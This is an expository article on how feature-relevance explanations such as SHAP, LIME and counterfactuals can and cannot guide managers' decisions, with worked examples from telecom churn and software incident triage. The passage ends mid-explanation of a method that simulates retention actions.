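# From feature-relevance explanations to managers' decisions

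## What a feature-relevance explanation says and what a manager has to decide

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a class. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not, and telephone companies use them to identify customers who are about to leave. The model usually turns the features of the case (its input variables, such as income or type of contract) into a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and then compares the score with a threshold. In many modern models, nobody can follow how the features produce the score by reading the formulas. Over the past decade, researchers have therefore developed methods that take a single prediction and list the features with a number for how much each contributed. Such a list is called a feature-relevance explanation, or feature attribution.

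Managers now often see these lists of contributions next to the score. But they have to decide whether to act, for which customers, machines or applicants, and at what cost, and none of this follows directly from the lists.

### One customer and two features

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026), for example, describes how phone companies usually try to keep customers who may cancel their contracts. The company scores all its customers on how likely they are to leave, sorts them into risk tiers and gives each tier a fixed treatment.

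Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model uses only two features, the contract (monthly or annual) and tenure, which is how long the person has been a customer (short or long). The four kinds of customer are equally common. The model gives new customers a score of 0.60 on a monthly contract and 0.20 on an annual one. It gives long-standing customers 0.26 on a monthly contract and 0.02 on an annual one. With a threshold of 0.50, the company flags only new customers on monthly contracts.

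Why did she get 0.60? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed an answer under the name SHAP. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Here the features are the participants, and the amount to divide is the gap between this customer's score and the average score. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

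$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average prediction when one knows only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In words, one adds the features one at a time, notes how far the prediction moves when *i* arrives, and averages over every order.

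Two features can be added in only two orders, so the sum is easy to do by hand. With no information about the customer, the best guess is the average of the four scores, 0.27. Given only that her contract is monthly, it is the average of 0.60 and 0.26, which is 0.43. Given only that her tenure is short, it is 0.40, and given both facts, it is 0.60. Adding the contract first raises the prediction from 0.27 to 0.43, a step of 0.16, and adding it second raises it from 0.40 to 0.60, a step of 0.20. The average of the two steps, 0.18, is the SHAP value of the contract. For tenure the steps are 0.13 and 0.17, which average 0.15. The two SHAP values add up to 0.33, the difference between 0.60 and 0.27. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it and meet two other conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's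 score never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more.

The same sums for the other three kinds of customer give the following.

| Customer | Score | Contribution of contract | Contribution of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, monthly contract | 0.60 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| New, annual contract | 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Long-standing, monthly contract | 0.26 | +0.14 | −0.15 |
| Long-standing, annual contract | 0.02 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

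If she took an annual contract, her score from the model would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40 rather than 0.18. The SHAP value is smaller because it compares her with an average customer, and half of the customers in that average also have monthly contracts.

"With an annual contract the score would have been 0.20, below the threshold" is a counterfactual explanation. It describes a case close to the actual one that falls on the other side of the threshold. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced this type of explanation. A person usually has several counterfactuals. Long tenure would also take this customer below the 0.50 threshold, to 0.26, but no offer can give her long tenure. The fall from 0.60 to 0.20 is a predicted risk reduction, which describes how the model responds to an altered input and doesn't establish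 whether the customer would stay longer.

The contributions also depend on the comparison that the analyst chooses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that every attribution method involves such choices, including the reference ("Compared to what?") and the meaning of a feature's absence. Suppose the retention team handles only monthly customers and therefore compares her with those alone. The baseline rises to 0.43, the contract contributes nothing because everyone in the comparison has the same one, and tenure contributes 0.17. The top feature is now different, although the model and the customer are the same. The analyst also has to choose how to treat an absent feature. To compute the prediction for someone known only to have a monthly contract, the analyst can average over the tenures of all customers or over those of monthly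 customers. The two give the same SHAP values only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), and in a real company long-standing customers more often hold annual contracts.

LIME is the other common method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered versions of the case, for instance by switching some of its features off, and run the model on each one. They then fit a linear model with few features to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original case. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. They describe the original model only near that case, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter there and be unimportant overall, or the reverse. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's usual settings do not in general produce contributions that sum to the prediction. Different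 methods can therefore rank the features of one case differently, so the top feature a manager acts on may depend on the choice of software. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From one customer to all customers

Managers rarely look at customers one at a time, so the usual next step is to condense thousands of local explanations into one ranking. The SHAP software defines a feature's global importance as the mean absolute value of its contributions over all the cases, which gives 0.16 for the contract and 0.13 for tenure in the table above. Analysts take absolute values because positive and negative contributions can cancel in a plain average. The contract's contributions of +0.18, −0.18, +0.14 and −0.14, for example, average to zero.

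The ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The figure for monthly contracts is 0.16 in either case, so a reader who sees only the ranking has to guess. A retention manager will probably guess right about contracts, but a guess about a feature such as the number of calls to the help desk is much less reliable.

The average hides rare cases as well. Suppose one customer in a hundred has asked how to take a phone number to another company, and this adds 0.40 to the score. The feature's global importance is about 0.008, well below that of a feature that moves every score up or down by 0.02. Yet for those customers, the request is very likely the most important fact. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says this measure confuses the size of an effect with the number of cases it affects, and recommends plotting all the individual contributions, with colour to show the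 direction.

People who build these models know about the weakness and use the ranking anyway. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, and all ten relied on it somewhere in their work, partly to explain models to colleagues. In a second study, seven developers saw the usual ranking alongside rankings by several other statistics, including the range between a feature's highest and lowest contribution. They became less certain that they understood the model, and that lower confidence was probably more accurate. They also worried about the time needed to use the extra rankings. Managers who receive explanations from developers will usually get the bar chart.

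### Readings that hold only for some models

Even a reader who sees the sign and the individual contributions can draw false conclusions from a SHAP value. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who uses a heart disease model for a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value of age is −0.22, and the doctor will naturally assume that similar patients of about that age get a similar value. The paper calls this reading stability, and it holds only if the model's predictions do not change abruptly in that region. In one of the paper's examples, age had a positive SHAP value for some of the patient's fifty nearest neighbours and a negative one for others.

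Next the doctor looks at a plot of SHAP values against age and sees that 53-year-olds have a value near zero. The doctor infers that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 (extrapolation), or that predicted risk generally rises with age (monotonicity). Both inferences require an additive model, whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. In a model with interactions, changing the age also changes the contributions of the other features. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the plot rises with age while the patient's actual score falls.

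The phone example contains a mild version of this. A new customer on an annual contract has a score 0.40 lower than a new customer on a monthly contract. The contribution of the contract accounts for 0.36 of this difference, falling from +0.18 to −0.18. The other 0.04 comes from the contribution of tenure, which falls from 0.15 to 0.11 although both customers have the same tenure.

Their remedy is an explanation card, a short sheet that the model's provider supplies with the explanation. For SHAP, the card covers a region around the case, such as its fifty nearest neighbours. It shows the spread of SHAP values there and, for each feature, a band marking how far the score moves when one varies that feature and holds the rest fixed. If the band is narrow, the everyday readings hold approximately within the region. If it is wide, the reader should not rely on them. For counterfactuals, the card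 lists the other changes under which the advice still holds. One sample card for a rejected loan applicant states that saving 100 marks will suffice as long as the applicant does not also open a checking account. The cards shift the work of interpretation from the reader to the provider, who can examine the model. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, and the SHAP version, with its plots and bands, is still demanding for a busy reader.

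### From the explanation to an action

All of these readings concern the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, object that most methods stop there and specify no "well-defined object of control", meaning what can be altered, by whom and within what limits. The objection is stronger for managers than for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A developer can clean the data and retrain the classifier. That kind of control is no use to a retention manager, who works with offers, a budget and a list of customers, none of which the SHAP values refer to.

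Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows. About three quarters still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

Going from a feature-relevance explanation to an action raises five questions. Does the feature's relevance reflect an effect in the world? Can anyone change the feature? Which change should they make, and what would it cost? Which group should the change apply to? Will the manager act?

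The trouble with effects is clearest in a simulation, where the true effects are known. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company whose customers renew or drop a subscription, trained a model on the data and computed SHAP values. These associated more bug reports with a higher chance of renewal, and larger discounts with a lower one. Both patterns were useful for forecasting revenue but misleading as advice. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they met and reported more bugs. Discounts helped a little, but the sales staff gave the largest ones to customers who seemed uninterested. The error was harder to spot for advertising, because its apparent benefit was plausible although its true effect was zero.

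Existing data can correct some of this. Advertising depended on usage and recent upgrades, both of which the company had recorded. Dillon and colleagues used these records to predict advertising and renewal separately, then checked whether the prediction errors were correlated, a procedure called double machine learning. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. On real sales data, *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that the estimated effect had the correct sign once the analysis included several such confounders. An experiment is a more dependable way to account for customers' need for the product, which nobody had measured.

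Researchers make the same mistake as managers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. When Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with known, simple linear relationships, the explanations typically failed to match even the signs of those relationships. The SHAP formula partly explains why SHAP fails. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average, so a feature that raises the score has a negative SHAP value for every customer below the average. Ragodos and colleagues would still use SHAP and LIME to generate hypotheses for testing, which seems the right use for managers too. A high SHAP value for the monthly contract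 is a reason to try an offer on some customers, but only a weak reason to extend it to all of them.

Whether a feature can be changed depends on who would change it. A phone company can offer a customer a different contract, but it cannot change the customer's tenure. A feature is actionable if the manager or the person concerned can change it. The attribution method does not distinguish actionable features from fixed ones, and it calculates the 0.15 for tenure in the same way as the 0.18 for the contract. Fixed features still help to find the customers who need attention.

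The explanation also leaves out costs. "Contract" becomes an action only when somebody chooses a term of twelve or twenty-four months and the discount that goes with it. Suppose the discount costs 40 euros and a customer who stays is worth 300. If the offer lowered the probability of leaving by 0.40, as the counterfactual suggests, the expected gain before the discount would be 120 euros. If it lowered the probability by only 0.10, the gain would be 30 euros and the offer would lose money. The SHAP value of 0.18 is not an estimate of either reduction. The calculation requires the uplift, which is the difference the action makes compared with doing nothing, and the customers most at risk are not always the ones who respond.

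The choice of group matters because a company cannot design an offer for each person, and the global ranking covers all customers at once. In the example, the contract ranks first, which might suggest offering annual contracts to all monthly customers. Switching to one would lower the model's score by 0.40 for new customers but by only 0.24 for long-standing ones, whose score was already below the threshold. A rule such as "if the contract is monthly and the tenure short, offer an annual contract" applies to a group rather than to one customer or all of them, and several methods can extract such rules from a model or its explanations.

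This work is wasted if the manager ignores the result and follows only habit or instinct. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports an evaluation of explanations for industrial equipment settings in which experts consistently skipped the breakdown of contributions and went straight to the recommendation. The developers responded by dropping the raw SHAP values and opening with one sentence on what to do. Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their performance, as happened with analysts in studies reported by *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026). Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore not enough. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They distinguish the most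 that any decision-maker could gain from it, the part of that gain that people's own judgement does not already capture, and the change that actually occurs when people receive it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call work on explaining a model actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose other than explanation. They write mainly about neural networks, but the definition carries over to feature-relevance explanations. Actionability varies along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work spells out the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action does any good. "Contract type is the most important feature" is low on both. "Offer new monthly customers a twelve-month contract at ten percent off" is concrete but untested. To validate it, the company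 would have to make the offer to a random sample of these customers and compare the share who leave with the share who leave among the rest.

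## Incident reports at a software company: turning single explanations into rules for groups

Infologic, a French company, sells software that other firms use to run their sales, factories and finances. When something goes wrong, a customer or a monitoring system files an incident report, and an on-call engineer has to judge how serious the problem is and which of about thirty services should handle it. In *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that chooses the service and a method for summarizing its explanations, which were too numerous for anyone to read.

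Remil and colleagues had about 170,000 reports from seven years and more than 1,000 servers. The features are the words in each report's title and summary, mostly in French, along with facts such as the type of software, the day and the hour. A neural network did best of the five types of model they tried, with an F1 score of 0.82. This score combines the share of a service's incidents that the model finds with the share of its assignments that are correct. Logistic regression, which is simple enough to read, scored 0.73. When the models could name three services instead of one, the gap narrowed to 0.96 against 0.94, so an engineer who wants only a shortlist would lose little by using the readable model. Remil and colleagues chose the network, so they had to explain it.

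They explained individual predictions much as LIME does, by fitting a linear model to 250 artificial variants of each incident. The model's coefficients show which words pushed the incident towards a service, for example "disk" and "full" towards the technical team. Each incident gets its own linear model, so 2,000 incidents produce 2,000 explanations.

### Incidents that can share an explanation

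To solve this, many incidents can share one linear model, as long as a short description picks out exactly those incidents. The algorithm starts with all incidents in a single group and fits one linear model to all their artificial variants. It then tries cutting the group in two at each value of each feature and fits a separate linear model to each half. It keeps the cut that gives the smallest sum of squared errors between the linear models' predictions and the network's. The algorithm repeats this, always splitting the group where the error falls most, until it reaches the user's maximum number of groups or no cut reduces the error. Finding the best possible grouping would take too long (the problem is NP-hard), so the algorithm only looks for the best cut at each step.

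The conditions used to split incidents into groups also describe each group. In a small invented example, Remil and colleagues divide seven incidents into three groups. One group contains the incidents that happened at a weekend and whose reports do not contain the word "java". The model assigns them to the technical team, and their shared explanation is 0.8 for "disk", 0.7 for "swap" and 0.4 for "full".

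A shared explanation can be misleading for individual incidents in the group. In the individual explanation for one of the three weekend incidents, "swap" had a relevance of 1.0 and "disk" only 0.1, but "disk" comes first in the shared explanation. An engineer who uses the shared explanation for that incident will start with the wrong word.

### What the evaluation measured

Remil and colleagues drew 2,000 incidents from their test data and let the algorithm form up to 200 groups, which took about three hours. The error fell steeply, then levelled off at around 25 groups. With 25 linear models, the F1 score for agreement with the network's choice of service was 0.87, against 0.88 for 2,000 separate models. A single linear model for all the incidents did clearly worse. The 25 explanations also differed from one another, with 93% of pairs having a similarity of 0.4 or less, where 1 means identical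 in direction.

This is a good but limited result for a company with more explanations than its staff can read. The 0.87 measures fidelity, which is agreement with the network, and the network itself is often wrong. Remil and colleagues also computed it on the same incidents they had used to build the groups, so it does not show how well the 25 descriptions would fit future reports. They also asked whether the groups help practitioners understand the model, but they answered this by reading four groups themselves and finding the words plausible. No on-call engineer used the groups, and nobody measured whether incidents reached the right service sooner.

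The four groups also show that a description can make a poor routing rule. One group contains the reports whose summary mentions "stock" but not "stats". The most common service in that group is the one responsible for stock, but it accounts for only about 41% of the reports, so an engineer who sent them all there would be wrong more often than right. The groups did give the developers one useful finding, a possible flaw in the model. In another group, the word "functionality" counted in favour of the technical team when it appeared in the title but against the team when it appeared in the summary.

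### Subgroup discovery and its usual score

The idea of a group with a description comes from subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining that searches for describable parts of a data set in which something of interest is unusually common. A description combines conditions on single features. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) gives a medical example with an age between 36 and 63, a cholesterol level between 235 and 500 and a maximum heart rate between 156 and 193. The search needs a score to rank descriptions because there are so many candidates. With 100 features of two values each, there are more than 1.3 million descriptions of up to three conditions (*Divisi*, 2025).

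The usual score is weighted relative accuracy. It multiplies the share of all cases that the rule covers by the difference between the class rate inside the group and the class rate overall:

$$\text{WRAcc} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\frac{k}{n} - \frac{K}{N}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *K* the number in the class, *n* the number the rule covers, and *k* the number it covers that are in the class. If 200 of 1,000 incidents belong to the technical team, and a rule covers 100 incidents, 60 of which belong to that team, the score is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04. A random 100 incidents would contain 20 from the technical team on average. The rule finds 40 more, which is 4% of the 1,000 incidents.

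| Rule | Incidents covered | Of these, in the class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 10 | 0.008 |
| Medium | 100 | 60 | 0.040 |
| Broad | 400 | 140 | 0.060 |

The broad rule scores highest although only 35% of the incidents it covers belong to the class. That ranking suits someone who wants an overview of where the technical team's work comes from. For routing incidents, though, the narrow rule is the only one of the three that an engineer could safely follow without looking at the report. The score doesn't account for how much harm a wrong assignment does, so the person using the rules has to judge that.

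Remil and colleagues replaced this score with the squared error of the shared linear model because they were looking for groups with a common explanation rather than a common class. Moranges and Guyet (2026), in *Amélioration de l'interprétabilité des explications de SHAP*, stay closer to the traditional approach. They argue that SHAP values remain abstract for clinicians, so they combine them with subgroup discovery to produce if-then rules from medical classifiers. In this preliminary study of four medical data sets, the rules covered most cases and had high weighted relative accuracy. When used to explain single predictions, they had over 90% fidelity for models with two classes. These figures don't measure whether the rules change how doctors treat patients.

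### Other routes from single explanations to groups

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from features that are often important together. For each class, the algorithm computes feature attributions for every case that the model assigns to that class. A feature counts as important for a case if it holds more than 1% of the total attribution. The algorithm then lists the combinations of features that are important together in at least 1% of the cases. For each combination, it finds the smallest box (one interval per feature) that contains those cases, and splits the box if too many cases of other classes fall inside. Finally, it picks a small number of boxes that together cover the class.

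Müller and colleagues tested this on 14 data sets with 50 neural networks each. In 687 of the 700 cases, they obtained rules that beat chance and included at least one for every class. For a data set on home equity credit lines, about 14 rules, few enough for a manager to read, reproduced the models' decisions with an F1 score of 0.86. Anchors, an older method that collects rules for single cases, needed about 68 rules to reach 0.89 when their number was not limited.

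They may be the wrong 14, though, because the disagreement between attribution methods carries over into the rules. One of the networks predicts whether a person will give blood. With LIME, the rule for donors required a recent donation and a fairly large total amount given in the past. With integrated gradients, another attribution method, it required only a very large total amount, and how recently the person had given blood appeared in the rule for non-donors instead. A blood bank that used these rules to decide whom to invite would write to different people depending on the attribution method, and it couldn't choose between the lists on fidelity, because the F1 scores were nearly the same (0.899 and 0.895).

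Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, a 2020 paper from IBM Research, leave the number of groups open. They fit the linear explanations of all cases at the same time and add a penalty for differences between them. Leaving out a term that keeps each explanation short, they minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_{z \in N_i} \psi(x_i, z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)^{\top}\theta_i\bigr)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert_2$$

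where *f* is the model, *θᵢ* the explanation of case *i*, *Nᵢ* its artificial neighbours, *ψ* a weight for closeness and *g(z)* the features of a neighbour. The weight *wᵢⱼ* records how strongly two cases should have similar explanations. When *β* is zero, each case keeps its own LIME explanation. As *β* rises, explanations merge into small groups, then larger ones, and finally into one for the whole data set. The result is a tree that one can read at any level.

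Thirty data scientists played loan officers in a test of the method. Each saw four groups of applicants made by one of three methods, assigned ten new applications to the groups and guessed the model's predicted repayment probability for each. With the tree, the mean squared error of the guesses was 0.033, a typical miss of about 18 percentage points. With the other two methods, one picking representative LIME explanations and the other clustering finished explanations, it was about 0.11, or 33 points. Participants chose the right group in an average of 7.5 of 10 cases with the tree, against 2.9 and 0.7 with the other two. These are large differences for such a small study, but the task was to guess the model's output, and people can become good at that without granting better loans.

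The tree's groups have no if-then description, so somebody has to recognise what their members have in common. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also applied the method to pump failures in 2,500 oil wells. An expert looked at two groups with the same type of pump and knew enough to see that the pumps came from different groups of manufacturers. For a maintenance manager, that is an interesting lead and perhaps a reason to talk to a supplier.

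Group counterfactuals start from counterfactual explanations instead of feature attributions. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, took the idea from dairy farmers who had tried a model that predicts udder infections. Five similar cows might get five different counterfactuals, so that one cow would have been healthy with a cell count of 19 and the next with 74. The farmers preferred a common target, such as 54 for all five, because it showed them a pattern in the herd. To find such a target, the algorithm generates a counterfactual for each case and identifies the features that change most often. It then takes values for these features from real cases on the other side of the threshold, inserts them into all five cases and keeps the values that reverse the most predictions.

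In the user study, 207 participants guessed whether a model would place people above or below an income of 50,000 dollars, first in 40 cases with explanations and then in 40 without. In the cases without explanations, people who had seen single counterfactuals were right 81.6% of the time, those who had seen group counterfactuals 83.9%, and those who had also received a hint that the cases belonged together 83.2%. The type of explanation had no significant main effect. Warren and colleagues report a significant trend and write of "modest but definite improvements", which seems generous. They tested for a trend in which the hint helped most, but people who got the hint did slightly worse on average than those who saw group counterfactuals without it. Participants were already right about 80% of the time at the start, which left little room for any explanation to help.

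### A faithful rule that recommends nothing

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) compare explanation types in *XALIGN*. They rate feature attribution as moderately actionable, because it "shows what matters but not how", and rules as highly actionable, because they show the boundaries for change. This is right as far as the model is concerned, since a rule with "stock" in it shows exactly where the model's behaviour changes.

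Suppose, however, that a rule for Infologic's classifier had perfect fidelity and read "if the summary contains 'stock' and not 'stats', the model chooses the stock service". Deleting the word "stock" from a report would then change the routing without fixing the customer's fault. Another of the groups that Remil and colleagues found covers incidents on supervision servers on Wednesdays between one o'clock and noon, and managers cannot change the day or the time. Even a condition that engineers can change, such as a server's memory use, would not help much here. The classifier was trained only on incidents, to predict which service handled each one, so it has no information about the servers on which nothing went wrong, and no explanation of it can show how to prevent an incident.

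Rules and attributions can also contradict each other about the same model. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues displayed both for a classifier of German credit applicants. For the feature that records other instalment plans, three attribution methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite. Such conflicts arise partly because the display counts how many rules use a condition, and a condition can occur in many rules that each affect few applicants. When three experts tried the display on weather data, all agreed they could see which features drove a prediction, but only one agreed they understood why the model had made it.

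### Action rules

An action rule is meant to include a recommendation. It joins two ordinary rules, one that leads to an undesired outcome and one that leads to a desired outcome. The analyst first divides the features into stable ones, which must be the same in both rules, and flexible ones, which may differ. The difference between the two rules is the recommended change, so the action rule can't recommend changing features that nobody can change. For a phone company, tenure would be stable and the contract flexible, and the action rule might be "if tenure is short, change the contract from monthly to annual, and the customer changes from leaving to staying".

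Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, mined such rules from 2,000 research articles that Czech expert panels had graded. A language model had rated each abstract for rigour, novelty, replicability and similar qualities. Among chemistry articles, 71.4% of those with medium rigour received a bad grade (50 articles), and 71.3% of those with high rigour received a good grade (249 articles). Research area is a stable attribute and rigour a flexible one, so the resulting action rule is for chemists to raise their rigour from medium to high.

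Balek and colleagues also give each rule a number they call uplift. If 50 articles are 71.4% of the medium-rigour group, the group has 70 articles, of which at most 28.6% already had a good grade. At the high-rigour group's rate, 71.3% would have a good grade. The gain is 0.427 × 70, or about 30 articles, which is an uplift of 1.5% of the 2,000 articles. The paper gives 15.0% and about 300 articles for this example. This must be an error, since only 70 articles qualify for the advice and the paper's other rules for single research areas range from 1.15% to 1.98%.

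The name is a bigger problem than the decimal point, because nobody acted here. The formula compares rigorous articles with less rigorous ones and assumes the second group would have fared like the first if they had been rigorous. But good research groups may write rigorous abstracts and also do better work for other reasons, in which case polishing the abstract changes the language model's rating but not the panel's. Balek and colleagues' own example risks this mistake, since they consider rewording their abstract to stress novelty and replicability.

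Their second data set, about 3,000 articles on coronaviruses with their citation rates, shows how badly this can go. The six main rules for getting from few citations to many all change replicability from yes to no. Under the strongest rule, authors in education should raise their rigour and stop mentioning that others can reproduce their results. This may accurately describe which articles attracted citations, but it is absurd as advice, and the method cannot detect the problem because it treats every flexible feature as a way to change the outcome.

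Costs are also missing, so some companies choose rules by profit and others keep a lookup table from features to offers. The more basic fix is to search for groups in which an action has a large effect instead of groups with a high class rate. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) does this with rules of the same readable form, "(A and B) or C". The algorithm starts from estimates of the treatment's effect on each case, and a setting controls how much effect to give up for a larger group. To get a fair estimate, one searches on one part of the data and measures the effect on the other, since the best rule found in a search scores well partly by luck.

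Such a search requires data on cases with and without the treatment. Infologic would need to record which measures, such as raising a memory limit, engineers took on which servers, and whether the incidents came back.

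## Telecom customers likely to leave: matching the top feature to a retention offer

A phone company can do only a few things for a customer who may leave, such as offer a longer contract, a discount, free technical support or an easier way to pay. The simplest way to use a feature-relevance explanation is therefore a lookup table that matches the customer's top feature to an offer. Two papers from 2026 build such tables, both from the same data, which is typical of the field. Mismar, Saleh and colleagues (2026) note in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* that most recent studies of departing customers rely on small public data sets, and name IBM's Telco Customer Churn file as the standard example.

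The file, which IBM distributes with its analytics software, describes 7,043 customers of a phone and internet company in California, 26.5% of whom left. According to IBM's *Telco customer churn (11.1.3+)* (2019), the company is fictional, so nobody can test a retention offer on its customers. The version that researchers use has 19 features covering the household, the services, the contract, the bills and tenure. Of these, contract type most sharply separates the customers who left from those who stayed. Among customers on monthly contracts, 42.7% left, compared with 11.3% on one-year and 2.8% on two-year contracts. IBM calls this a correlation and asks whether monthly contracts are just easier to break.

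### A table from features to offers

Sandeep Gaddamwar, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications*, wants to replace the single treatment for each risk tier with one that fits the customer's reasons. His software takes a customer's three largest SHAP values and looks up the features in a table that the retention team maintains. The offer for a short tenure and a monthly contract is a discounted annual contract. For fibre-optic internet and high monthly charges, it is a service quality check and a bill credit. Customers who pay by electronic check get a reward for switching to automatic payment, and those without technical support get it free for 60 days. The employee sees the risk tier, three reasons in plain language and the recommended offer.

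The SHAP values only determine which row applies. People chose the offers, and the explanation doesn't show that 60 days of free support is the right response to a customer who never bought any. One row conflicts with the paper's reading of the data. Among customers who paid by electronic check, 45.3% left, compared with 15.2% of those who paid automatically by credit card. Gaddamwar thinks the most likely reason is that people who pay by electronic check have a looser relationship with the company. If so, switching payment method to collect a reward doesn't change that relationship, and there is no reason to expect it to lower the risk, although he says it will.

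### Tenure at the top of the ranking

In Gaddamwar's logistic regression model, tenure has a mean absolute SHAP value more than 2.5 times that of any other feature. Since no offer can change tenure, the table pairs it with the contract and lists an offer about the contract. In his example of a customer with a predicted probability of leaving of 0.941, short tenure contributes most by a wide margin, followed by the monthly contract. He writes that the chart makes the case for a contract upgrade obvious, but it is obvious only if the reader ignores tenure, the largest contribution.

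The feature that most lowers this customer's predicted risk of leaving is low total charges. Total charges are roughly the monthly charge multiplied by tenure, so a low total is mostly another sign of a new customer, and new customers leave more often. The model has split this one fact between two correlated features, tenure and total charges, and given them opposite signs. An employee who took the chart literally would conclude that having spent little makes the customer less likely to leave.

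The table also depends on a feature ranking that differs between studies. El Attar and El-Hajj (2026), in *Explainable AI-driven customer churn prediction*, used the same 7,043 customers but ranked contract type above tenure. They used different models, and how they coded the contract may also matter. They converted it to a number of months (1, 12 or 24), whereas Gaddamwar gave each contract type its own yes-or-no column, which splits the contract's importance over several bars in the chart.

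Tenure was also among the top predictors when Mismar and colleagues studied a real operator, unlike IBM's invented company, with tens of millions of prepaid customers. Contract upgrades, the usual way to retain customers with short tenure, aren't an option for prepaid customers. The researchers' software turns SHAP plots into English sentences, such as one saying that customers with lower tenure tend to have a higher risk of leaving. This is accurate, but a manager can't act on it. The second most important feature was an index of the network quality customers experience, including video quality and buffering. The operator could improve that, but Mismar and colleagues say that only an analysis of treatment effects would show whether doing so, or running a retention campaign, reduces departures.

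Ekanayake and De Alwis (2025) are less careful in *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention*. They found that tenure and complaints dominate the SHAP ranking for an online shop, and they expect better complaint handling to "yield immediate results". But their feature records only whether a customer complained, not how the shop handled the complaint, so its SHAP value doesn't show what better handling would achieve.

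### The projected savings

Gaddamwar projects that a retention campaign would preserve $199,000 to $319,000 of revenue. It would target the 1,408 customers with the highest scores, a fifth of the total, of whom about 937 are actually leaving. For the lower figure, he assumes that a quarter of these 937 accept an offer and that each is worth $850 over the next year (0.25 × 937 × $850). For the higher figure, he assumes that 40% accept.

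No company has run the campaign, and he calls the figures illustrative. The calculation leaves out the cost of the offers, including those made to the 471 customers who would have stayed anyway. It also assumes that everyone who accepts stays because of the offer. Suppose that half of those who accept would have stayed without the offer or leave despite it, that a quarter of the 471 also accept, and that each accepted offer costs 100 dollars. The gain is then about 64,000 dollars. The calculation does not use the SHAP values, so the projection would be the same if the company made one standard offer to everyone on the list.

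The design's remedy is to keep some customers out of each campaign, measure the uplift and update the table accordingly, but he has not tried it.

### A rival that simulates every action

In *CARRE*, Kim, Park and Cho (2026) compare a table of this kind with a method that does not use feature relevance. They trained a logistic regression on 5,634 of IBM's customers. Of the other 1,409, they kept the 313 whose predicted probability of leaving was at least 0.5. They then defined six actions, chose a relative cost for each, and specified how each would change the customer's record. The last column of the table shows which top SHAP feature leads to which action.

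| Action | Cost | Change in the customer's record | Top SHAP feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | 1.0 | Electronic check becomes bank transfer, with paperless billing | Payment method |
| Online security | 2.0 | Service added | Online security |
| Technical support | 2.0 | Service added | Technical support |
| 12-month contract | 2.0 | Monthly contract becomes one-year contract | Contract or tenure |
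| Discount | 3.0 | Monthly and total charges fall by 8% | Monthly or total charges |
| 24-month contract | 3.5 | Monthly or one-year contract becomes two-year contract | None |

The rival method simulates the actions. For each one, it alters the customer's record as the table describes, runs the classifier again and notes the predicted risk reduction. It then subtracts a penalty for cost:

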